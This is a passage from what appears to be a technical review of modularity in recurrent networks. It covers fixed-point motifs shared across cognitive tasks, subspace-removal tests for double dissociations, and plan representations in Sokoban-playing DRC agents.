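Here rᵢ(j, t) is the activity of unit *i* at time *t* for stimulus *j* in task A, r̄ᵢ(t) is its average over all stimuli, and the angle brackets average over stimuli and time. Suppose a unit outputs 0, 1 and 2 for three stimuli in one task, and always outputs 1 in another. Its average activity is 1 in both tasks, but its task variance is 2/3 in the first and 0 in the second. The measure therefore misses a unit whose activity varies with the task but not with the stimulus.

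Grouping units with similar scores gave about 15 clusters. Two of the tasks required the network to judge one stimulus channel and ignore the other. Removing one cluster ruined performance on the task that relied on channel 1 and left the other tasks intact. Removing another did the same for the channel 2 task, a double dissociation. Removing a third cluster, which served both channels, impaired all the decision tasks tested.

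This result is much cleaner than those from clustering by weights. But as Driscoll and colleagues point out, it didn't explain why the damage was so selective in a network where any unit can connect to any other. They explain the selectivity in terms of fixed points.

### Fixed points and attractors

A fixed point is a hidden state that the network's update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Take a network with one tanh unit:

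$$h_{t+1}=\tanh(2h_t+x)$$

With an input x of 0, a state of exactly 0 stays at 0. A state of 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64, and settles near 0.96. A state of −0.1 settles near −0.96. The two end states are point attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them, and 0 is an unstable fixed point. The unit can therefore remember one bit, the sign of its state. Other constant inputs give different fixed points:

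| Constant input x | Attractors | Unstable fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 and 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.91 and 0.98 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.99 | None |

An input of 1 sends every state towards 0.99. When the input returns to 0, the unit settles at 0.96, so it stores the fact that the input was positive. An input of 0.3 can't move the state from negative to positive, however long it lasts, because the lower attractor still exists. That attractor merges with the unstable point and vanishes when the input x reaches about 0.53. This is a bifurcation, a change in which fixed points appear, vanish or change stability.

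*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar one-bit memory as its basic example. It also describes networks trained to store three bits, whose stable fixed points typically lie at the corners of a cube, with unstable ones along its edges.

A network needs more than two attractors to store a direction, which can take any value on a circle. It needs something like a ring attractor, which is a closed loop of fixed points. In a simple example, the state has a distance r from a centre and an angle θ, and each update moves r halfway to 1 and leaves θ unchanged. If the state starts at r = 0.6 and θ = 30°, r moves to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 while θ stays at 30°. The network corrects errors in the distance but not in the angle, so it can hold any direction, but noise makes the stored direction drift.

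Large networks have too many units for anyone to find fixed points by hand. The standard procedure, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes, searches for hidden states that minimise

$$q(h)=\tfrac12\lVert F(h,x)-h\rVert^2$$

where F is the network's update. At each fixed point, researchers then compute the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a small change in each unit's current state affects every unit's next state. Its eigenvalues show whether small deviations shrink (below 1), grow (above 1) or persist (near 1). For the one-unit network the Jacobian is a single number, 2(1 − h²) when x is 0. It is 2 at the unstable point and about 0.2 at the attractors. Driscoll and colleagues accepted states with q anywhere between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³, so some of their fixed points are really places where the activity moves slowly.

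### One trial, four dynamical systems

Driscoll and colleagues used 15 of the 20 tasks, with simpler stimuli. Without noise, most of their networks follow the update

$$h_{t+1}=0.8\,h_t+0.2\,f\big(Uh_t+(Wx+b)\big)$$

where f is usually softplus. The inputs change only at certain moments in a trial, and between those moments Wx + b is constant. The network then behaves like one with no input and a different bias. Each task period is therefore its own dynamical system, with its own fixed points, even though the weights never change.

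A network trained only on MemoryPro, which has to remember a direction and then report it, goes through four periods:

| Period | Input | What the activity does |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Rule and fixation | Settles at a fixed point in the centre of a ring |
| Stimulus | Rule, fixation and direction | Moves to a fixed point that depends on the direction |
| Memory | Rule and fixation | Moves to a point on the ring that stores the direction |
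| Response | Rule only | Follows a ring that the output weights can read |

The network has the same weights and input in the context and memory periods, so it has the same fixed points in both. But the activity starts in different places, so it ends at the centre in one period and on the ring in the other. A mask over the weights cannot describe this difference, because the weights do not change between the periods.

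To find out whether the memory and response rings were related, Driscoll and colleagues blended the two inputs:

$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{memory}}+\alpha\,x_{\text{response}}$$

Driscoll and colleagues raised the blending parameter α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found a ring of fixed points at every step. As α increased, the ring rotated from directions of activity that don't affect the network's output into directions that do. They therefore consider it a single ring attractor that performs both jobs.

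In the one-unit network, the upper attractor moves smoothly from 0.96 to 0.99 as x goes from 0 to 1, so by this test both inputs share it. The lower attractor disappears before x reaches 1, so the two inputs don't share it.

### Which tasks share a motif

In a network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, activity during the stimulus period moved away from an unstable fixed point and toward a different stable point in each task. Afterwards, both tasks used the same ring, which stored the direction of the response rather than that of the stimulus. A stimulus at 0° in the pro task and one at 180° in the anti task therefore led to the same part of the ring.

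Driscoll and colleagues calculated each unit's variance separately for every period of all 15 tasks. This distinguishes a unit that helps process a stimulus from one that helps remember it, even when both serve the same task. Sorting the results revealed blocks of units that varied together in periods with similar demands. For example, one block served responses from memory, and another served immediate reactions to a new stimulus.

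They repeated this for 48 combinations of settings, including the type of network, the activation function and the starting weights, with three networks for each. Similar groups of task periods appeared throughout, and trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained networks. In tanh networks, the groups did not correspond to individual units, but the relationships between task periods were similar.

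Blending the rule inputs of different tasks showed what some of these blocks do. Two tasks require the network to decide whether both stimuli fall in the same half of the circle. These tasks share a pair of point attractors, which store only which half a stimulus fell in. Tasks that require the exact direction share a ring attractor. A few task periods, such as the one in which the network reacts immediately in the opposite direction, had a group of their own.

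Driscoll and colleagues also examined two tasks that shared nothing in the stimulus period. In DelayAnti, the network waits and then responds in the direction opposite the stimulus. In ReactPro, it responds immediately in the direction of the stimulus. Activity in the two tasks started far apart and moved in largely separate subspaces. When they blended the rule inputs, the fixed point nearest the end of the activity's path jumped abruptly and its stability changed. This shows that sharing isn't just a result of putting all the tasks in one network. However, this was an easy case, because the tasks differ in both direction and timing, and ReactPro's stimulus period is also its response period.

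### How one set of weights supports several modules

Driscoll and colleagues next removed clusters of units by setting their outputs to zero for whole trials. Removing one cluster impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points in the stimulus period hardly moved, but in the response period the ring no longer rotated towards the output. Removing a cluster tied to anti stimuli left the fixed points of MemoryPro nearly unchanged. Other removals separated the two stimulus channels from each other, and memory for categories from memory for exact directions.

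These results explain how removing a cluster for a whole trial can damage just one part of the trial, which the earlier experiment left open. The cluster is needed only in the periods whose fixed points depend on it. The detailed examples all come from one network, though, and we don't know how cleanly the effects of the same lesions would separate in the others.

The update equation also suggests how an input can switch a motif on. Near a fixed point, the effect of the recurrent weights on each unit depends on the slope of that unit's activation function. For softplus, the slope is about 0.99 when the incoming sum is 5 and 0.007 when it is −5. An input that pushes a unit's sum far below zero therefore almost disconnects the unit from the rest of the network, and another input can reconnect it. In the 20-task network, the rule input for each of the two channel tasks strongly inhibited the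 units that served the other task.

This works somewhat like the switches in parameter decomposition, except that the network does the switching itself, using only inputs it has already received. It also solves the problem that unrolled modules are tied to step numbers. Driscoll and colleagues varied the length of every period at random, so a motif has to start when the input changes rather than at a particular step.

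Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times larger, without any noise, and were surprised to find that these networks shared motifs too. Sharing may therefore not be just a way to save space in a small network.

That seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, whose networks learned two separate adders. The difference is probably due to routing. Their two sums had separate inputs and outputs, while the memory tasks all use the same outputs and most of them use the same kinds of stimuli.

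### Learning a new task through one input

If motifs are reusable, a network should be able to learn a new combination of them without changing its recurrent weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze all the existing weights and trained only those from a new rule input. A network of 256 units has 256 of these new weights, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights. The networks learned MemoryAnti quickly.

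They then varied the earlier training, using five networks for each condition:

| Tasks learned first | Relevant motifs | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 others | Anti stimulus and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti stimulus and memory | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Very slow or unsuccessful |

Two well-chosen tasks were nearly as useful as fourteen. Blending the inputs confirmed that the new task used the anti motif from DelayAnti and the memory motif from MemoryPro.

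The networks without an anti motif reused the memory ring but developed new dynamics for the stimulus period, even though training could change only the rule input. So a trained input can create a motif as well as select one, much as a trained mask might build a subnetwork that the full network never used. Success at a new task therefore doesn't prove that its parts already existed. The speed of learning and the blending results are better evidence that they did.

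When the held-out task had a period unlike any in the other tasks, training only the rule input generally gave a worse final result than training a whole network on that task. This was true of the two tasks that require comparing exact directions.

The 20-task experiment included a stricter test, with no further training. The experimenters combined existing rule inputs as "anti" plus "delayed pro" minus "pro", and the network performed the delayed anti task well. A similar sum failed for a task that required matching two stimuli, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between tasks.

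### Evidence from other networks

In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) found a double dissociation in LSTMs trained on a different problem. Their 20 agents searched for a goal on an 8 × 8 grid of objects that changed on every trial. At each step, an agent could choose a direction or one of the neighbouring objects. The agents mostly chose directions but tended to switch to choosing objects when they were near a landmark or the goal, as people did on the same task.

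For each agent, Lan and colleagues picked the 10 units whose memory best predicted the outputs for directions ("vector" units) and the 10 that best predicted the outputs for objects ("transition" units). (One figure caption gives 20, but 10 fits the reported total of 600 units, which includes a control group.) Removing the vector units did more harm when only directions were allowed, and removing the transition units did more harm when only objects were allowed. When both were allowed, removing either group also shifted the agents towards the other strategy.

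The result was consistent across agents, but it is less surprising given how Lan and colleagues chose the units. A unit whose activity predicts the direction outputs may just drive those outputs, so removing it would hurt direction choices even if both strategies relied on the same earlier calculations. Further measurements suggest that the units do more than drive outputs. Vector units carried more accurate information about the locations of the agent and the goal, while transition units carried more accurate information about whether a landmark or the goal was next to the agent. Lan and colleagues did not look for fixed points, so these are functional groups of units, and we don't know whether each group runs a distinct motif.

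Clusters also appear in networks built to be more like the brain. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, used 12 related tasks to train networks whose units communicate by brief pulses. They describe specialised clusters and clusters that serve a mixture of tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applied the task-variance method to networks trained on five kinds of choice, and consistently found one cluster active in all the tasks and others that mattered in only one or two.

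There is some evidence of the same kind of reuse in animals. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) trained mice to compare two tones separated by a delay, then wait again before responding. The mice had to remember a tone during the first delay and whether to lick during the second. A classifier trained to read the tone from medial prefrontal activity in the first delay could also read the choice from activity in the second, so the area seems to use one memory subspace for different contents at different times. Osako and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to reproduce the recordings, and found that silencing particular clusters disrupted particular computations. Because these networks were fitted to the mice's activity, they show that such clusters could perform these computations, but they are not independent evidence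 that training produces such clusters.

### Where the method is weak

Whether two motifs count as the same depends on several judgements. The number of unit clusters depends on where researchers cut a tree diagram of similarities, and Driscoll and colleagues call their threshold arbitrary. For two of their lesions, they combined neighbouring clusters. They also had to choose which fixed point to follow, sometimes from hundreds. They usually chose the one closest to the activity at the end of the period, but for the category tasks they chose the closest unstable one because it seemed more relevant.

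Blending also can't prove that two tasks don't share a motif, because if a straight blend between two inputs passes through a bifurcation, another route might avoid it. A path with no bifurcation can wrongly suggest that two tasks do share one. The network h → tanh(0.5h + x) has exactly one fixed point for every input, and that point moves smoothly from −0.90 to 0.90 as x goes from −1 to 1, but it would be odd to say that the two extremes share a module. Driscoll and colleagues guard against this by requiring the fixed point to keep roughly the same position and stability, though researchers still have to decide how much movement to allow.

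Doing all this for every pair of tasks takes a lot of work, which is a serious obstacle for larger networks. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, offer a partial shortcut, which is to measure how strongly small changes to the weights would alter the network's activity over a trial. This sensitivity rises near a bifurcation because disturbances there die away slowly. In the one-unit network, the Jacobian at the lower attractor reaches 1 as the attractor vanishes, so a small disturbance hardly shrinks from one step to the next.

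Hazelden and Shea-Brown computed this measure for a 15-task network while changing the fixation input from its response value to its memory value. In MemoryPro, the measure peaked in the range where a separate search found that the fixed points changed, so it can show where to look for such changes. But other slow changes can produce similar peaks, and they say that establishing reuse would still require analysing each task.

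Their network also behaved differently from those of Driscoll and colleagues. It had a ring during the memory period, but its activity collapsed towards a single fixed point when the fixation input was 0. By the blending test, memory and response would share a motif in Driscoll and colleagues' networks but not in this one. The number of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference, since Driscoll and colleagues also describe fixed points that rotate towards the output in a 15-task network. The response period is short, so the network may still give the right answer if the collapse is slow. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task have equivalent arrangements of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. If that held generally, motifs would be more reproducible than parameter components, but the MemoryPro results suggest it doesn't always hold.

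The analysis can also be automated by fitting a simpler model to a network's activity and reading the dynamics from that model. Versteeg and colleagues include a multitask network in their benchmark for such models, and warn that a model can reproduce the activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. *JEDI* (2026) compares its inferred fixed points with those of a network trained on MemoryPro, but only visually. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also uses MemoryPro, and considers only the context and memory periods. MemoryPro is a sensible first test because the right answer is largely known, but these results don't show that the methods can find unfamiliar motifs in harder tasks.

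Fixed-point analysis may not suit harder tasks, because it works best when the input stays constant long enough for the activity to settle. The networks that Imtiaz and colleagues trained to label parts of speech, for example, receive a new word at every step. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not capture the dynamics involved in continuously changing inputs and complex output patterns well. Their tasks also produced no limit cycles, repeating loops of activity that can help a network time its responses.

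The choice of tasks probably matters most. The experimenters built the 15 tasks from a small set of parts, such as remembering, categorising and reversing a direction, and Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the motifs are modular because the tasks are modular. The order of training also matters. Driscoll and colleagues trained their networks on all the tasks mixed together, but in the earlier experiment some networks learned their tasks one after another, with a method that protected the weights important for old tasks. In those networks, far more units served both channel tasks, and the separate groups largely disappeared.

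## Modules spread across all units: splitting the activity space

Suppose a network stores two quantities, a = 3 and b = 1, in two units as

$$u_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\approx 2.83,\qquad u_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\approx 1.41$$

Later parts of the network can recover both, because a = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and b = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. If an experimenter sets u₁ to zero, the recovered values of a and b become 1 and −1, and if they set u₂ to zero, both become 2. Either lesion damages both quantities, so the network appears to have no separate parts. But rotating the state by 45 degrees turns (2.83, 1.41) into (1, 3), with b on the first axis and a on the second. Setting either coordinate to zero and rotating back then removes one quantity and leaves the other unchanged.

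Saha and colleagues argue that many networks that seem to lack modules have modules spread across all their units. Driscoll and colleagues had already suggested this for tanh networks. To test the idea, Saha and colleagues trained a change of coordinates for each network and then removed parts of the activity in the new coordinates.

### Three kinds of map

The method multiplies the list of unit outputs h by a matrix Q and divides the result into three blocks:

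$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks are subspaces for two chosen functions, A and B. The third, the residual, holds everything else, since a network that performs many tasks has plenty of activity that belongs to neither. Saha and colleagues compare three kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before:

- **Reordering:** Q only changes the order of the units, so each unit goes whole into one block.
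- **Rotation:** Q can mix units but preserves all lengths and angles.
- **General map:** Q can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

The general map is useful when a network stores two quantities in directions that aren't perpendicular. If u₁ = a + b and u₂ = b, then a lies along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. No rotation can put them on separate axes, but the map z₁ = u₁ − u₂, z₂ = u₂ gives z₁ = a and z₂ = b.

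This map stretches some directions 2.6 times as much as others, a ratio called the condition number. If u₂ were 0.01b, the map would have to multiply it and any noise in it by 100, and the condition number would be about 200. Without a limit on the condition number, a map could separate two functions by magnifying differences too small to matter in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* why it also matters that the map is linear. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm for its task. In their experiments, nonlinear maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying who receives an object in a sentence, even though those models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained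 model.

### Training the map and removing a subspace

For recurrent networks, training adjusts Q to lower

$$L = E_A\big(f_A(z_A),\,y^A\big)+E_B\big(f_B(z_B),\,y^B\big)+\lambda R(Q)$$

Here f_A and f_B are new linear readouts trained to produce the correct outputs yᴬ and yᴮ from their own blocks, and R keeps Q within the chosen family. Each block must therefore contain enough information for its task. But it can also contain information about the other task, and the new readouts can use information that the network itself does not use.

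The evidence for modules comes from removing a block. At every time step, the experimenters compute Qh, set one block to zero, map the result back and let the network continue:

$$h' = Q^{-1}MQ\,h = Ph$$

M is a diagonal matrix with zeros for the removed block and ones elsewhere. In a simple recurrent network, removing the block is equivalent to replacing the recurrent matrix U with UP and changing the output weights in the same way. Each removed direction takes a rank-one component out of U. This removal is therefore a kind of rolled decomposition and can't show at which steps a task needs the subspace.

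A double-dissociation score summarises the results:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B),\;0\big)$$

Here s_A is the intended drop in accuracy on task A after removing A's subspace, and s_B is the same for task B. The side effects c_A and c_B are the drops in accuracy on the task each removal was meant to spare. The score is the smaller intended drop minus the larger side effect.

Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. Their average accuracy was:

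| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops average 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects average 3.6 and 2.6, which gives a score of 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. Removing the residual lowers both accuracies by about 15 points, so the residual contains something both decisions depend on.

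The highest realistic score depends on the task. Guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so removals that reduce each task to guesswork without affecting the other would score only about 0.37. For tasks in which the network reports a direction, an answer within 36 degrees of the correct one counts as correct. Guessing then gives 20%, and the highest realistic score is closer to 0.8. A score of 0 can mean either that each removal damages both tasks or that one removal is perfectly selective and the other does nothing.

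### Results in recurrent networks

The main experiment used networks of 256 units trained on 11 of the 20 tasks from the earlier experiment. Saha and colleagues compared Anti, in which the network responds in the direction opposite the stimulus, with DM1, in which it indicates the stronger of two stimuli.

| Way of dividing the activity | Softplus score | Tanh score |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
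| Trained reordering of units | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks separate well even when split by unit, and a rotation brings their score close to the ceiling. In the tanh networks, splitting by unit achieves almost nothing, but a rotation or general map gives a clear, though partial, double dissociation. A score of 0.47 means that removing a subspace either leaves some of its task working or noticeably damages the other task.

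The zero for tanh units doesn't rule out a grouping of units that would work. The ranking used each unit's variance only at the last step of the stimulus, although the removal lasted the whole trial. The trained reordering used a soft mixture of units that then had to be rounded to a true reordering, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Even so, the difference between 0.08 and 0.37 is large.

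Driscoll and colleagues suggest that softplus networks use separate units because motifs that might interfere with one another need perpendicular subspaces. If units can only be positive, the perpendicular subspaces that need the least activity lie along the units, so training that penalises activity favours them. Suppose a and b vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Two units that store them directly have an average total squared activity of 0.67. If the units instead store the sum and difference, as in the opening example, the difference unit needs a constant offset of 0.71 to avoid going negative, which raises the average to 1.17. A tanh unit can be negative, so it doesn't need the offset.

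*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) develops a theory of this effect for networks with non-negative, energy-efficient activity. According to the theory, variables get their own units if the combinations of values they take are sufficiently spread out, even if the variables aren't statistically independent. In the example, if a and b were always nearly equal, the second unit would need hardly any offset, so mixing a and b would take almost no extra energy.

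Tanh networks differ from ReLU and sigmoid networks by more than a rotation. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained hundreds of networks on a similar motion-and-colour task and fitted small circuits to their activity. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context signal inhibited the units for the irrelevant stimulus. In tanh networks, it pushed those units to the top of their range, where further input has little effect, and pushed the relevant units to the bottom.

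Suppose the context gives a relevant unit an incoming sum of −2 and an irrelevant unit a sum of 2. Their outputs, −0.96 and 0.96, cancel. A stimulus that adds 1 to both sums changes the relevant unit's output by 0.20 and the irrelevant unit's by only 0.03. But setting the irrelevant unit to zero removes the 0.96 that cancelled the relevant unit's output, which disrupts a decision that doesn't depend on the irrelevant stimulus. Some of the side effects in tanh networks may arise this way. Replacing activity with its average value would test this, but Saha and colleagues report only results from setting it to zero.

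In their own motion-and-colour networks, reordering and rotation both scored close to zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The general map needed about 15 dimensions to reach 0.28. They also tested the single direction that best predicted motion strength, accounting for 77% of its variance. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a direction, like a selective unit, can carry information without being needed for accuracy.

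### Would any two tasks separate?

A flexible map trained on two tasks the researchers chose might find a separation even if the network has none. The results for other pairs of tasks are evidence against this. The table gives the best score obtained with any subspace size and limit on stretching.

| Pair | What the tasks share | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | No computation | 0.704 | 0.472 |
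| DM1 and the same task with a delay between the stimuli | The whole of DM1 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and the same task with a second channel to ignore | The comparison | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The map clearly can't separate every pair. However, the only one of these pairs it separated was chosen because its tasks share nothing except the outputs they use to report a direction. This is reasonable evidence that tanh networks keep unrelated tasks fairly separate, but it doesn't show that related tasks are built from separable parts.

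Saha and colleagues ran two further controls on the motion-and-colour networks, where the trained maps averaged 0.261. For each network they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the trained map, and these averaged 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010.

The comparison with random maps also addresses an older objection to double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to chance. Among many damaged networks, a few will fall in the tails of a bell curve and do unusually badly on one kind of item or the other. If chance could produce the separation of motion and colour, some of the random maps should have separated them nearly as well as the trained map did, but none did.

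Saha and colleagues don't report these two controls for Anti and DM1. The controls would be useful there because the researchers checked the maps every 100 rounds of training and kept the one that did best on a quick substitute for the removal test.

Even with these controls, a high score shows only that two tasks use different directions. The network could still be performing the same computation twice, as with the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found. If the activity in two tasks lies in subspaces that share no direction, some invertible map can always erase one task's activity and leave the other's untouched. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space almost certainly share no direction.

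A trained subspace can also affect the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem in experiments that copy activity from one run into another, but removing a subspace can cause it too. Suppose unit c is 1 or −1 in task A and 0 in task B, but has no outgoing connections. Unit d connects to the output but is always 0. Removing the direction (1, 1) changes the state (c, d) from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) in task A, which disturbs the output. In task B, the state stays at (0, 0). The removal therefore harms only task A, even though the network never used c.

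Training can favour such effects if it rewards large changes in the output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied language models in which a trained direction changed the answer more than copying the entire state did, by a factor of three in one small model. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of the state approximately add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state moves the answer by 1 and the trained part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole state removed most of the excess. Saha and colleagues' training is less exposed to this problem because it rewards accurate readouts rather than damage, although they do favour damage when choosing which map to keep.

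Another approach looks for subspaces that are as independent as possible, without choosing any tasks. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches for a rotation and a set of block sizes that bring each data point close to its nearest neighbour within every block. A wrong division combines unrelated features, which scatters the points. After the search, researchers still have to find out what each block does.

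### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in trained image and language models. They separated content from style in images, and syntax from meaning in sentences. The training examples came in matched sets, such as an image, the same scene in a different style, and a different scene in the same style. Training pulled the images of the same scene together in the content subspace and the images in the same style together in the style subspace.

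The researchers tested the subspaces mainly by retrieval. Given a new image or sentence, they found its nearest neighbours in each subspace and checked whether these matched it in the right way. The table shows the relative advantage of the correct subspace when only the nearest neighbour counts. A value of 0 means matches are equally common in both subspaces, and 1 means there are none in the wrong subspace.

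| Map | Content, Swin-Base | Style, Swin-Base | Syntax, Pythia 410M | Semantics, Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General map | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

(Swin-Base is a transformer for images, and Pythia 410M is a small language model.)

Rotations and general maps again do much better than sorting units, but they don't fully separate content from style. A value of 0.31 means the style subspace still finds images with the same content 69% as often as the content subspace does. The difference is larger among the nearest 99 neighbours, where the content subspace finds 5.3 times as many content matches as the style subspace. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but the ResNets hardly separated content from style.

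The separation in Swin-Base disappeared when the labels were shuffled. Separating the exact content of digit images from the identity of the digit also failed, as it should, since the content determines the digit. However, the limit on stretching was loose, and some of the image maps had condition numbers around 10,000.

These results are weaker evidence for modules than those from recurrent networks, because retrieval closely resembles the training objective and doesn't involve removing anything from a working model. They show that a linear map can separate the information, but the model may not use the two parts separately. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

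## Weights reused across depth: planning networks, looped transformers and state-space models

An ordinary recurrent network applies its weights once for each new input. Some newer designs apply the same weights several times before producing an output, so a weight can matter on one pass and not on the next even though the input hasn't changed.

A convolutional LSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state is a grid. Each square of the grid holds one number per channel, and small filters, called kernels, compute its new values from the old values on that square and its neighbours. The DRC design stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times, in steps called ticks, before each action. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) explains that the last layer's output goes back into the first layer at the next tick, so three sets of weights provide nine layers of computation.

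A looped transformer sends its hidden state through the same block of layers again and again. *Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the basic form as

$$h_0=P(x),\qquad h_{r+1}=F(h_r),\qquad \hat y=G(h_R)$$

where F is the repeated block, R is the number of passes, and P and G are optional layers before and after the loop. A block of four layers that runs eight times is as deep as a 32-layer transformer, with about an eighth of the weights.

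A state-space model such as Mamba is closer to an ordinary recurrent network. It reads text one token at a time and carries a state forward, but it is used for the same tasks as a transformer language model.

### A network that plans box moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC networks learn the game from rewards by trial and error, without a built-in planner. They solve more levels when given extra ticks before the first move.

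Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside one of these networks. For each square, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the 32 numbers the network held there to predict which way a box would next leave the square, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would arrive. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When they made the player wait for five moves, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks.

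To test whether the network uses this plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for the first move of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
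|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely. The effect on boxes in the first layer is therefore modest, but the third layer's results are hard to explain unless the plan influences the network's actions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained DRC network and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of its 96 hidden-state channels, 20 each show where boxes will move in one direction, 10 do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Another 8 select the next action, 8 mostly mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. The readability of single channels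 is a little unexpected, since the network's outputs pass through tanh, and the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues mixed their functions across units. The channels may be readable partly because an LSTM's gates act on each one separately.

The kernels that connect the path channels build the plan. Take a row of six squares between a box and a target, and suppose the channel for "right" starts out active at both ends. In a simplified version with only on and off values, one kernel copies activity one square forward and another copies it one square back:

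| Step | Channel for "right" |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 0 0 0 1 |
| After one step | 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| After two steps | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which makes the route turn. These have smaller weights, so routes tend to continue straight. At a wall the activity becomes negative, and the same kernels carry the negative values back along the route, erasing it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near one wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. The same set of weights therefore both extends and prunes routes, depending on the sign of the activity.

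When two routes cross the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions inhibit each other until only one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. The network also has long-term channels that take no part in this mutual inhibition. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move. Once the first box has gone, the channel for its move stops inhibiting the short-term channel for the second move, which then becomes active. The weights stay the same, and the change in activity determines when the second move transfers to the short-term channel.

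Zeroing a channel completely would remove both its memory and its current computation. Taufeeque and colleagues instead erased only what the channels carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute the rest:

| Channels whose memory they erased | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

This is a sensible ablation for a recurrent network, and it shows that the long-term plan is mainly in the path channels. It doesn't show that the other channels are unimportant, because those that select the next action can work from current information alone. Changing these action-selecting channels made the player take a chosen alternative action at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the box channels and 53.2% for the player channels. The player channels matter only when the player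 isn't pushing a box.

The forget gate mattered less than one might expect in an LSTM. Replacing its values with their average at the first tick of each move reduced performance by only 2.7%, and doing the same to the cell state reduced it by 21.3%. When the hidden state or any other gate was replaced this way, the network solved no levels. Most of the memory evidently passes through the hidden state and the kernels that read it.

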